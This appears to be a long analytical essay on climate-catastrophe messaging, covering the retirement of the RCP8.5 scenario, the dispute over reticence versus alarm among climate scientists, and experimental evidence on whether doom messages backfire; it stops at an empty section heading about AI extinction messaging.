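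Mann and Hotez call Hansen a soft doomist and say he confuses pessimism about policy with the physics of the climate. They are right that the two are different, but Hansen's view on climate sensitivity is a claim about physics, which other scientists can test regardless of his opinion of politicians. Mann and Hotez also weaken their own case by describing 1.5°C as "catastrophic planetary warming" that the world can still avert. If 1.5°C is a catastrophe, people who expect to pass it have reason to think a catastrophe is coming. Mann's highway analogy is a better answer to them because it still holds if the world misses a target.

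Other writers defend frightening people on practical grounds. In Resilience's *Climate communication is irrationally optimistic* (2026), journalist Theresa Leisgang and co-author Gerriet Schwen complain that hopeful stories about the climate increasingly lack any critical look at how bad things are. They hope a realistic picture of collapse will make people more determined to do what matters. But they also write that the question is "not whether collapse will happen or when", which assumes the claim that Nicholas and colleagues disputed.

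The climatologist Wolfgang Knorr, whom Bendell quotes, makes the more modest claim that climate scientists have "only a very superficial understanding" of how vulnerable modern society is to climate shocks. If he is right, they can correct Bendell about ice and methane and show that he had no proof of collapse, but they are poorly placed to judge how likely collapse is.

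## Do scientists overstate or understate the worst climate outcomes?

Scientists have done both. For about a decade, many researchers overstated how much carbon dioxide people were likely to emit, because they treated a very high pathway for greenhouse gas emissions as the expected future. But official assessments from the same years understated how fast the seas might rise. Scientists on both sides of this debate accept that warming is dangerous, though politicians who oppose climate policy have often quoted one side against the other.

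### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate modellers cannot forecast what governments and companies will do, so they run their models on scenarios, each with its own assumed emissions. RCP8.5 was the highest of the four they used in the 2010s. RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", and 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011), in *RCP 8.5*, assumed a large population, slow income growth, modest technical progress and no climate policy. In this scenario, coal use rises about fivefold by 2100. When the IPCC used RCP8.5 in 2013, its best estimate was 4.3°C of warming by the end of the century.

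The designers of RCP8.5 meant it as a high-end case, and more than nine-tenths of the other no-policy scenarios in the literature had lower emissions (Hausfather 2019, *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*). But researchers used it to show what would happen if governments did nothing. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, attributes this misunderstanding partly to a delay. Climate modellers needed emissions figures by 2010, in time for the next IPCC report, and energy researchers planned to follow up with matching assumptions about population, growth and technology. These came out in 2017, about five years late. Until then, researchers who wanted a scenario with no climate policy had only RCP8.5 among the four available.

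Hundreds of papers called the RCP8.5 emissions scenario "business as usual". Riahi had described it in his paper as "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning the upper end of a range of business-as-usual scenarios. He told Hausfather he wished he had been clearer.

RCP8.5 seemed less far-fetched in 2011 than it does now, because global emissions had grown by 30 per cent in a decade and coal use by nearly half. Modellers also liked it because strong warming is easier to tell apart from natural variation. That makes it useful for model experiments, but isn't evidence about whether it will happen.

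### "Realistic" or "useful"

In January 2020, Hausfather and Glen Peters, a climate researcher in Norway, published a comment in *Nature* asking colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They expected the policies then in force to lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research centre, reports that they feared calling the worst case "business as usual" could make people defeatist and make cutting emissions look more expensive than it is. They also wanted scenarios to come with at least rough probabilities, because otherwise users would supply their own.

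Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. Its total emissions since 2005 were within 1 per cent of the real total, and they thought it was also the best match out to mid-century. They regarded scenarios as planning tools that nobody could test against future emissions. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, Hausfather and Peters wanted "realistic" scenarios, while Schwalm's group wanted "useful" ones.

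The 1 per cent match is weaker evidence than it sounds. It compares running totals, which can obscure recent changes, and yearly emissions had already flattened. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) report in *Factcheck* that yearly emissions over the past decade have been closer to RCP4.5, a medium scenario. The match to mid-century also relied on uncertain estimates of emissions from land use, such as clearing forests. Hausfather and Peters objected that Schwalm's group had these emissions rising when the standard scenarios had them falling. Schwalm's group answered that land-use emissions had repeatedly failed to peak when forecasters expected, and that the amount of carbon dioxide in the air is what matters.

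A bigger problem is that most of the emissions in RCP8.5 have not happened yet. In SSP5-8.5, the scenario that replaced it in 2017, people emit about 7,600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2024 to 2100:

7,600 ÷ 77 years = 99 billion tonnes a year

That is about two and a half times what people emit now, so a good match up to 2020 could not show that emissions would reach that level. The choice of scenario matters much less when planning for 2040, because the scenarios produce similar climates until around then.

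Estimates of the scenario's probability vary widely. A group of economists including William Nordhaus estimated a 35 per cent chance that emissions would exceed RCP8.5 by 2100. In another study, energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5 per cent chance among futures without climate policy. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024) put the chance of exceeding SSP5-8.5's emissions in 2100 well below 1 per cent. A 35 per cent chance would justify preparing for RCP8.5, whereas a scenario with a chance below 1 per cent is still worth studying but is a poor basis for most estimates of future damage.

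Some climate scientists disliked the *Nature* comment for other reasons. Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but thought this "not very substantive". Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, complained that a *Wall Street Journal* article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather. Mann's complaint was a fair warning about how people would use the argument, but it did not show that Hausfather was wrong about coal.

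### A lower ceiling

The critics of RCP8.5 have now largely won the argument. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues described seven scenarios for the next round of climate models, which will inform the next IPCC reports (*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*). They wrote that emissions as high as SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions. In the new High scenario, governments roll back their current climate policies, while in the Medium scenario they keep the policies of 2025 and add no new ones.

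The final emissions figures came out in September. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model:

| Scenario | CO2 emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| SSP3-7.0 (old) | 5,140 | 3.7°C |
| High (new) | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| Medium (new) | 2,814 | 2.9°C |
| Very Low (new) | 310 | 1.6°C |

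The highest scenarios in the three previous generations all led to 4.6 to 4.9°C of warming, so this is the first time the top of the range has fallen. The bottom has risen slightly because emissions did not start dropping in 2020, as an older scenario had assumed they would. Even in the Very Low scenario, warming peaks at about 1.8°C before falling.

These temperatures are middle estimates, and the climate could respond more strongly. For the High scenario, the model gives a range of 2.6 to 4.4°C. Warming also continues after 2100. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster write that the current-policy path has a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150, and that by then the High scenario reaches roughly the warming that RCP8.5 produced in 2100.

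Hausfather and colleagues credit real progress in policy and technology with around 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C drop from RCP8.5 to the preliminary Medium scenario. They got this figure by comparing Medium with the average of the old no-policy scenarios, about 3.5°C. The remaining 1°C comes from RCP8.5 having been unusually high to begin with. They admit that no one can know what would have happened without that progress, so 0.7°C is a reasonable guess.

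Van Vuuren's group did not attach probabilities to the new scenarios, even though Hausfather and Peters had asked for them in 2020. The group calls a scenario plausible if it has more than a negligible chance of happening, and acknowledges that this is a subjective judgement. It also assumes that climate damage does not affect the economy or emissions, an assumption that matters most in the hottest scenarios. Readers could still mistake the Medium scenario for a forecast, although the group says it should not be considered the most likely outcome.

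### "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

Opponents of climate policy had been using the criticism of RCP8.5 for years before the new scenarios appeared. Project 2025, a policy programme from the conservative Heritage Foundation, called for the US Environmental Protection Agency to stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios" based on it. In May 2025 a White House executive order on "gold-standard science" listed RCP8.5 as an example of misleading government science. The order stated that "presenting RCP 8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading", which is almost exactly what Hausfather and Peters had written.

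On 16 May 2026 President Donald Trump posted that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He presumably meant the IPCC, which had made no such admission and does not produce scenarios, as McSweeney and colleagues explain. A separate research programme coordinates the scenarios and revises them for each generation of climate models. Science Feedback found websites using the change to call RCP8.5 "junk science" and to accuse climate advocates of exaggerating. On 23 November Trump claimed in another post that a UN group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science. Raw Story's *'GONE! GONE! GONE!' Trump posts baffling climate rant saying science was 'withdrawn'* (2026) reproduced the post. Yandell (2026) found in *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'* that this had not happened.

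The president's argument undermines itself, because if governments follow his example and abandon their climate policies, the world moves towards the High scenario. Hausfather and colleagues point out that his administration has also ordered coal plants to stay open.

But climate scientists had left themselves open to the attack. *How different are RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 climate change impacts?* supports their view that retiring a scenario is how science should work. It also supports critics' complaints that the change took too long, that researchers mislabelled the scenario, and that some now give climate policy most of the credit for making it implausible. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who had criticised RCP8.5 for years, treats the change as a forced retreat in his post *The Retreat Continues* (2026).

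Hausfather and Peters probably could not have prevented the misuse. If they had kept quiet in 2020, the scenario would have looked just as wrong in 2026, and climate scientists could not have pointed out that their own colleagues had corrected the error. The false parts of Trump's posts did not come from their work.

### Climate Endgame

Some researchers complained that the worst case gets too much attention, but eleven others argued the opposite in *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They asked whether climate change could cause societies worldwide to collapse or even humans to go extinct, and called the subject "dangerously underexplored". They defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply.

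They gave reasons for taking that seriously but did not estimate how likely it was. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C on the best estimate, but they cited an 18 per cent chance of more than 4.5°C. By 2070, under the SSP3-7.0 scenario, some 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million now. Many of those places already have fragile governments. Crop failures, wars and financial crises could also make one another worse, and few studies look at these interactions. Text searches of IPCC reports showed that warming of 3°C or more received less coverage than its likelihood justified.

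They repeated that RCP8.5 matched emissions to date, and wrote that faster economic growth "could make RCP8.5 35% more likely". This appears to misstate the economists' estimate of a 35 per cent chance of exceeding RCP8.5's emissions.

In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed that researchers should study catastrophic outcomes but denied that researchers were neglecting them. RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 accounted for about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts. Burgess and his colleagues considered both scenarios implausible, along with SSP3-7.0, and proposed the lower SSP2-4.5 as a more reasonable high-end case. Under that scenario, the IPCC expected 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming, and economists projected damage of about 2 to 15 per cent of world output in 2100, though average incomes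 in most countries would still more than double.

They also warned that fear of catastrophe can do harm. They said exaggerated forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s had contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy. Talk of climate catastrophe, they added, might be worsening young people's mental health, and they cited a survey in which 45 per cent said thoughts of climate change affected their daily lives. That survey cannot separate the effect of exaggeration from that of accurate bad news.

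In their *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues answered that counting mentions of a scenario does not count research on catastrophe. A study of wheat yields under RCP8.5 assumes very high emissions, but does not ask whether hungry countries would go to war. Very high temperatures could also arise from lower emissions if the climate proved more sensitive than expected. They listed five layers where things could go badly: emissions, the earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each layer had a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, they wrote, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the chain would still be 5 per cent:

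1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049

The arithmetic is correct, but the 99 per cent figure is invented and the calculation assumes that a failure in any single layer is enough. High emissions would kill a quarter of humanity only if the climate, harvests or governments also responded badly. If catastrophe required failures in at least two layers, the same figures would give a chance of about 0.1 per cent, some fifty times smaller. The layers are not independent either, as Kemp and colleagues acknowledge, which could raise that figure. The calculation therefore shows why the links between layers need research, but it does not establish how large the risk is.

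The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both want research on catastrophe, and both can be right about the literature, because it contains many studies of extreme emissions and very few of how societies might break down. They differ over what researchers should study next. Burgess's group worried that more work on extremes would crowd out research on more plausible futures, and they judged the danger largely by projected economic damage. Kemp's group thought such projections miss the outcomes that matter most, and compared climate policy to buying insurance.

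The 2026 scenarios partly support both sides. SSP3-7.0 is now above the top of the range, as Burgess's group had argued it should be. But SSP2-4.5, which the group had offered as a high-end case, is now close to the Medium scenario. *Climate Endgame* defined "extreme" climate change as warming of 3°C or more by 2100. The middle estimate under current policies is 2.9°C, so the chance of reaching 3°C is not far from even. The definition is therefore a poor guide to rare events, but those odds support the paper's call to study what 3°C would do.

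Kemp's group also twice cited nuclear winter as a worst case that helped the cause of disarmament, but the evidence that it helped is inconclusive.

### The side of least drama

Kemp's group blamed the neglect of severe outcomes partly on a culture in which climate scientists try not to seem alarmist. James Hansen had made the same complaint in a 2007 paper, "Scientific reticence and sea level rise". He recalled that a lawyer in a court case had challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century. He could not name one on the spot, though he knew specialists who were privately very worried.

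That year the IPCC had projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, leaving out any future speeding up of the flow of ice into the sea because scientists could not yet model it. Hansen thought readers would mistake this partial figure for the whole danger. To show what it might conceal, he supposed that melting ice sheets added 1 centimetre in the decade from 2005 and that the amount doubled every ten years:

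1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 = 511 centimetres by 2095

Hansen admitted that he could not prove the doubling time, and so far ice loss has not doubled that quickly. From 2016 to 2020, Greenland and Antarctica together lost enough ice to raise the sea by about 1 millimetre a year, close to his starting rate and about half of what doubling would require by then. But he was right that the IPCC's range was too low. In its 2021 report, the IPCC put the likely rise for very high emissions at 63 to 101 centimetres, entirely above the old range, and said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres.

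Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues tested for reticence more systematically, by comparing several predictions with what happened. Carbon dioxide and temperature had stayed within the ranges the IPCC had projected. Sea level had risen by about 3.3 millimetres a year since 1993, compared with a central projection of less than 2. Arctic summer ice had shrunk by nearly 8 per cent a decade since the 1950s, about three times as fast as the average climate model showed. They also found overestimates, but fewer, and concluded that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They suggested that a scientist who raises a false alarm loses more respect among colleagues than one who misses a real danger.

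The comparison shows that important forecasts were too mild but does not prove why. The IPCC left out faster ice flow because it lacked a usable model, and less cautious scientists would have lacked one too. Reticence better explains how the IPCC presented the omission, since readers noticed the 59-centimetre figure and overlooked that it excluded faster ice flow.

### Forecasts that ran too high

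Several well-known projections ran too high, which suggests that scientists don't always lean towards mild forecasts. In 1990 the IPCC expected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions kept growing, and the world warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade. Hansen's own middle scenario from 1988 projected about 50% more warming than occurred. In a 2019 review, Hausfather and three colleagues found that 10 of 17 model projections made between 1970 and 2007 agreed with observed temperatures. The number rose to 14 when they corrected for actual emissions of greenhouse gases and other pollutants. The models' physics was mostly right, and much of the error came from assumptions about emissions, as it did with RCP8.5.

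Some errors were in the physics. Several of the climate models built for the IPCC's 2021 report produced far more warming than is consistent with the historical record, so the IPCC gave them less weight. A 2016 study projected that Antarctic ice could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100 under RCP8.5. Five years later, much the same team cut its central estimate to 34 centimetres.

Even Arctic sea ice has become a less clear example of scientists understating climate outcomes. September ice has declined little since about 2005, probably because natural variation has temporarily offset some of the effect of warming. Anyone who extended the steep losses of 2007 or 2012 in a straight line would have forecast far too much melting, as Peter Wadhams did.

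Scientists have tended to assume too much growth in emissions, but the IPCC's early estimates of ice loss and sea level rise were too low. This record does not support a general bias in either direction. Calling climate scientists "alarmist" or "reticent" as a group hides this difference, and a reader who adjusts every forecast up or down by the same amount will make some of them less accurate.

### Hansen, Mann and the speed of warming

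Scientists had the same dispute over temperature in November 2023, when Hansen and his colleagues published "Global warming in the pipeline". They argued that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 4.8°C, above the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C. They also forecast that warming would speed up from 0.18°C per decade to at least 0.27°C after 2010. Their main reason was that China's controls on coal smoke and a 2020 limit on sulphur in ship fuel had removed some of the cooling sulphate from the air.

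Michael Mann replied within days that the evidence did not support these claims. He argued that surface temperatures were rising steadily, at about the rate climate models had predicted, and that the change in ships' fuel was too small to matter much. He added that "the truth is bad enough", as he has often told people he considers doomists, although Hansen was making a forecast that others could test.

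Later evidence favours Hansen on the speed of warming. A statistical study in 2024 could not yet detect a recent change in the warming trend, because a few hot years can easily be mistaken for a change. But in 2025 Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun from the temperature record, and found a clear acceleration since about 2015. Piers Forster's annual update of climate indicators put human-caused warming at 0.27°C per decade from 2015 to 2024, at the bottom of the range Hansen forecast.

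Faster warming does not by itself show that Hansen is right about carbon dioxide. Ordinary climate models also project faster warming when sulphate pollution falls, as Hausfather has pointed out, so Mann could accept the acceleration and still reject the figure of 4.8°C. Hansen and Mann were arguing about both the acceleration and the effect of carbon dioxide, and headlines about whether warming had "accelerated" made it hard to tell which argument Hansen was winning.

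### Arguing over "tipping points"

In December 2024 Robert Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and nine colleagues argued in *Nature Climate Change* that the popular term "tipping points" lumps together very different processes and conveys urgency without telling anyone what to do. Because scientists don't know where most of the thresholds lie, governments cannot easily turn them into goals. Kopp and his colleagues also thought the phrase led people to confuse physical thresholds with policy targets such as 1.5°C.

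David Armstrong McKay, Timothy Lenton and colleagues favour the term "tipping point", but their 2022 review applies it to changes on very different timescales. They estimated that tropical coral reefs and the Greenland ice sheet both have thresholds near 1.5°C. Past that point, the reefs would die within about ten years, while the ice sheet would take something like 10,000 years to melt. A diver and a city planner need very different advice about these changes.

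Lenton, who also co-wrote *Climate Endgame*, defends keeping the term "tipping point". In the 2023 *Global Tipping Points Report*, he and his colleagues define it by whether a change becomes self-sustaining, and argue that governments that plan only for gradual change will respond too late. This answers the criticism that the term is vague better than the criticism that it is useless, because a government can accept the definition and still not know when to act.

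The 2025 edition of the report said that warm-water coral reefs were passing their tipping point, which it put at about 1.2°C of warming. Some coral scientists disagreed, arguing that reefs vary and that some could survive 2°C if people also reduced pollution and overfishing. They agreed that reefs were in grave danger, but worried that people would take "tipping point" to mean "too late" and stop protecting the reefs that might survive.

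## Do alarming messages backfire?

Alarming messages sometimes backfire, but less often than critics of alarm suggest. In the largest experiment on a climate "doom" message, the message made people more willing to spread information but not to do anything harder. Michael Mann's claim that doomism leads to inaction is therefore too simple. The other common charge, that warners lose credibility when they exaggerate, is harder to test because the loss may come years later, when a forecast fails.

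### Fear and inaction

Critics of frightening messages often cite "Fear Won't Do It" (2009), in which Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole asked people in Britain how they felt about pictures and symbols of climate change. Images of disaster caught people's attention and made the subject seem important, but also left people feeling unable to do much about it. The researchers used interviews, discussions and picture-sorting exercises with small groups, and did not measure what anyone did afterwards. Their work shows how fear could lead to helplessness, but not how often it stops people from acting.

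The best-known experiments on the question came two years later. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) argued that catastrophic forecasts threaten the belief that the world is just, because innocent people would suffer. People who hold that belief may protect it by denying that the planet is warming.

In the first experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, 97 Berkeley undergraduates read an article about global warming that ended with either disaster or possible solutions. The disastrous ending made students with a strong belief in a just world more sceptical, and the hopeful ending made students less sceptical. For the second experiment, Feinberg and Willer recruited 45 people online. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest unscrambled sentences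 with the opposite meaning. After a frightening climate message, the first group was 29 per cent more sceptical and 21 per cent less willing to cut its carbon footprint, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*.

Those are large differences from very few people. Psychologists often express an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, an experimenter needs roughly this many people in each group:

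16 ÷ *d*²

Reliably detecting a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group. Feinberg and Willer had 22 or 23 per group, so they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.84 or more, and messages about climate change rarely have effects that large. When a study this small does find an effect, its estimate is likely to be too large.

Both researchers later accepted this criticism. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), including Feinberg, called the original studies underpowered in their replication plan, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, and proposed new ones with 6,860 people. The plan contains no results, so the 2011 finding remains an interesting possibility based on 142 people.

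Evidence from outside climate research, however, suggests that frightening messages generally work. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, covering 27,372 people, from experiments on messages meant to frighten. On average, the messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction (*d* = 0.29). The effect was about twice as large when the message also assured people that they could do what it recommended. The team identified no circumstances in which fear backfired.

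Most of those experiments were about health, where a frightened person can often remove much of the danger on their own. A smoker can quit and a traveller can get vaccinated, but nobody can stop the planet warming by changing their own habits. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence against a general law that fear paralyses people, but weaker evidence about dangers that only governments or companies can reduce.

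### A doom message in 63 countries

In the largest test of alarming messages about climate change, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people to one of eleven exercises meant to encourage climate action, or to a control group that read a literary passage. One exercise was a "doom and gloom" text, which the researchers quoted on the website Resilience. It closely follows the opening of David Wallace-Wells's "The Uninhabitable Earth", one of the most disputed articles on climate change. The text told people worried about polar bears and rising seas that "you are barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

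Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs and about climate policies. They also said whether they would share a fact on social media about how much people can cut food-related emissions by giving up meat and dairy for two meals out of three, which was not a frightening message. Finally, they could earn real trees for a planting charity by searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second one. Each completed page earned one tree, up to eight.

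The doom message increased willingness to share by 12.1 per cent compared with the control group (likely range 9.8 to 14.6), more than any other exercise did. The effect extended to people who mostly did not believe in climate change. But its readers planted fewer trees than the control group, and the message reduced support for climate policies among those whose belief in climate change was low to moderate.

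Mann's supporters can cite the tree-planting result, and Wallace-Wells's can cite the result on sharing. However, despair may not be why some exercises reduced planting. Those exercises also took the longest, so participants in the online survey may have lost patience. One of them was writing an affectionate letter for a child to read in the future, which increased support for climate policy more than any other exercise. Despair does not easily explain why writing such a letter would reduce planting.

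Vlasceanu and colleagues found that some of the exercises reduced tree planting even after adjusting for the time each one took, so fatigue may not fully explain the effect. They suggested that people who had just read about a vast problem might have thought planting a few trees was futile, but they did not test this. In every group, people who were willing to share the fact also tended to plant more trees, which makes it less likely that promising to share it eased people's consciences and replaced the harder work of planting.

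Even the largest changes in opinion were small. The best exercise raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the letter raised policy support by 2.6. Average belief was already about 86 out of 100, so it had little room to rise.

### Hope, purity and radical action

Later researchers have found messages that are better than doom at getting people to campaign, though the best ones are not always cheerful. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective message was that collective action had worked before and that taking part feels good. It raised public advocacy, such as joining a climate group's mailing list or promising to attend a march, by 10 percentage points (*d* = 0.30), and political advocacy, such as signing a petition, by 6 points (*d* = 0.16).

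*Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (The Stanford Daily, 2026) slightly oversimplifies the results when it reports that messages built on positive emotions did better across the board. Two of the top-performing messages contained bad news. The one that raised financial advocacy most, by 6 points, appealed to the purity of America's landscapes and called on people to fight what was tainting them "before it is too late". The one that most increased promises to fly less and eat less beef corrected people's ideas of what climate change would cost their own households. A third message, which paired threats such as droughts and stronger hurricanes with possible solutions, did not come top on any measure.

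Nobody knows how long these effects lasted. Goldwert and colleagues contacted people again two weeks later, but only a quarter replied, too few to show whether anything had changed.

Persuading people to donate money is harder still. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten strategies that researchers cite most on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. In *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026), Jan Voelkel compares short messages to a session of physical therapy, which shows what would have to change but does not fix the problem permanently.

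Stronger words do not seem to help much either. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* tested two messages on 10,527 people. One said that scientists agree humans are warming the planet, and the other added that scientists agree this is a crisis. Both messages corrected misperceptions about what scientists think (*d* = 0.47 for the plainer one) and slightly increased belief in climate change. Adding "crisis" made no difference in either direction. *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis of "The 2024 State of the Climate Report"* (2025) found a similar result for a real warning by scientists, subtitled "Perilous Times on Planet Earth". The warning hardly changed attitudes or intentions, whether people read the original or a journalistic version.

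Optimistic messages can backfire too. In 2016 Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found that Americans who read good news about global emissions saw climate change as less of a risk, which weakened their motivation to act on it. But *Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior* reports a 2022 experiment in which hopeful messages made people more optimistic and led them to behave in greener ways while researchers watched. A hopeful message gives people a reason to act when it says the problem can be fixed, but not when it says the problem is already being fixed.

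Reading a single message for a few minutes may also be a poor test of doomism, which people usually absorb over years. Surveys can measure such settled beliefs, and they do not support a simple link with inaction. The University at Buffalo's *Study links climate anxiety to social media use* (2025) reports that belief in climate doom predicts support for radical action. The researchers defined doom as the belief that climate change will cause societies to break down, not that nobody can prevent it. Someone who expects collapse unless governments change course has a strong reason to protest.

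In a 2019 survey of Americans, Jennifer Marlon and colleagues found that people who doubted others would do enough about climate change tended to support climate policy more, while those who thought humans could not do anything about it tended to support climate policy less. The survey cannot show whether the beliefs or the policy views came first, but the pattern suggests that telling people nothing can be done does more harm than telling them the outcome will be terrible.

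### When forecasts fail

The closest experimental evidence on how failed forecasts affect trust in science comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, though no experiment can reproduce what Carl Sagan's failed forecast about the Kuwait oil fires did to his reputation. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, testing ways to present forecasts from disease models. Playing down the uncertainty increased support for science-based policies in the short term. When people then learned that scientists had reversed their projections, the benefit shrank, and in some cases trust in science fell.

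This supports the critics of exaggeration, but the scientists in those experiments lost trust after sounding too certain and then changing their forecast. That can also happen to someone who forecasts too little harm.

Tornado warnings give some evidence of how people behave outside surveys. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different rates of false alarms. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people than otherwise expected, probably because people who have sheltered from several tornadoes that never came are slower to shelter from the next. These areas may also differ in other ways that the researchers could not fully measure. And residents learn within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, whereas someone who warns of a catastrophe in 2100 will not live to see whether it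 happens.

### Admitting doubt

Stephen Schneider worried in 1989 that scientists would lose the public's attention if they included caveats. Experiments suggest that caveats do little to reduce trust in scientists. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) showed numbers with and without their uncertainty to 5,780 people in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. A numerical range reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly, while a vague statement that the number might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

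An experiment by Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) is more useful to people who issue warnings, because it separates the worst case from the full range. They showed nearly 1,200 Americans forecasts of sea level rise, all of which gave a most likely figure. Adding only the worst case did not increase trust in the scientists, but adding both the best and the worst case did. The gain disappeared when the scientists also said that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify.

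Howe's result gives some support to Schneider's later view that leaving out either the better or the worst cases is irresponsible, but it does not show that mentioning only the worst case destroys trust. The last part of the experiment is more troubling, because "we cannot put a number on this" is often true. It is certainly true of how much would burn in Karachi or how societies would respond to 3°C of warming.

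Other experiments have had broadly similar results. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, a plan for a new study, cites a 2023 study by Hendriks, Janssen and Jucks in which participants tended to credit scientists with more expertise when the scientists presented both sides of an argument. The plan also warns that findings about scientists in general may not apply to climate scientists, whom people tend to see differently.

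### Taking a political position

Sagan's critics thought his campaign for disarmament damaged the science. John Kotcher and colleagues tested a mild version of this complaint in 2017. They showed 1,235 Americans a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post by him. In some versions of the post, Wilson only reported a finding or described the risks. In others he called for action, and in two he backed a specific policy, either limiting carbon dioxide from coal power plants or building more nuclear plants.

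Wilson lost credibility only when he recommended nuclear power. His other statements, including the one about coal plants, did no detectable harm, and none of the posts reduced trust in climate scientists as a group. This suggests that people react more to which policy a scientist supports than to whether he supports one at all. But Wilson was a stranger making a single post, whereas Sagan campaigned for years on a subject that divided the country.

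Taking sides in party politics is riskier. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president, and Floyd Zhang (2023) later surveyed about 4,000 Americans and told some of them about the endorsement. Donald Trump's supporters who were told trusted *Nature* much less and asked for far fewer of its articles on Covid-19 when Zhang offered them. They also trusted scientists in general slightly less, while the views of Biden's supporters hardly changed.

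People who issue warnings can therefore lose credibility by advocating for a cause, but mostly among those who dislike the cause. Advocates who care mainly about their supporters may never notice the loss.

### Why concern, action and trust can part company

It would be convenient if a message that worried people also made them act and trust the speaker. In these experiments it often does not, and an invented example shows how the first two can separate. Suppose that a woman rates the harm from climate change at 50 out of 100 and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her effort will help. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of her reason to act:

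50 × 0.20 = 10

Then she watches a terrifying film. She now rates the harm at 100, but the problem looks so vast that she puts her chance of helping at 8 per cent:

100 × 0.08 = 8

Her concern has doubled, but her reason to act has fallen by a fifth. If the film hadn't changed the 20 per cent, her reason to act would have doubled too. People don't make decisions by doing this calculation, but it fits Tannenbaum's finding that frightening messages work better when people also hear that they can do something.

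The time or money an action takes also matters. Sharing a post takes a click, while searching pages of numbers takes time and donating takes money. A small rise in concern may be enough to make people share a post but far too little to make them donate, which would explain why Voelkel and colleagues could change attitudes but not donations.

Trust depends on things that may not be in the message, such as the speaker's record and politics. It also changes on a different timescale. An experimenter who asks about trust five minutes after an alarming forecast will record how confident the speaker sounded, because the forecast has not had time to fail. Kreps and Kriner's experiments are valuable because they let people learn of the reversal.

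### Testing messages about AI extinction

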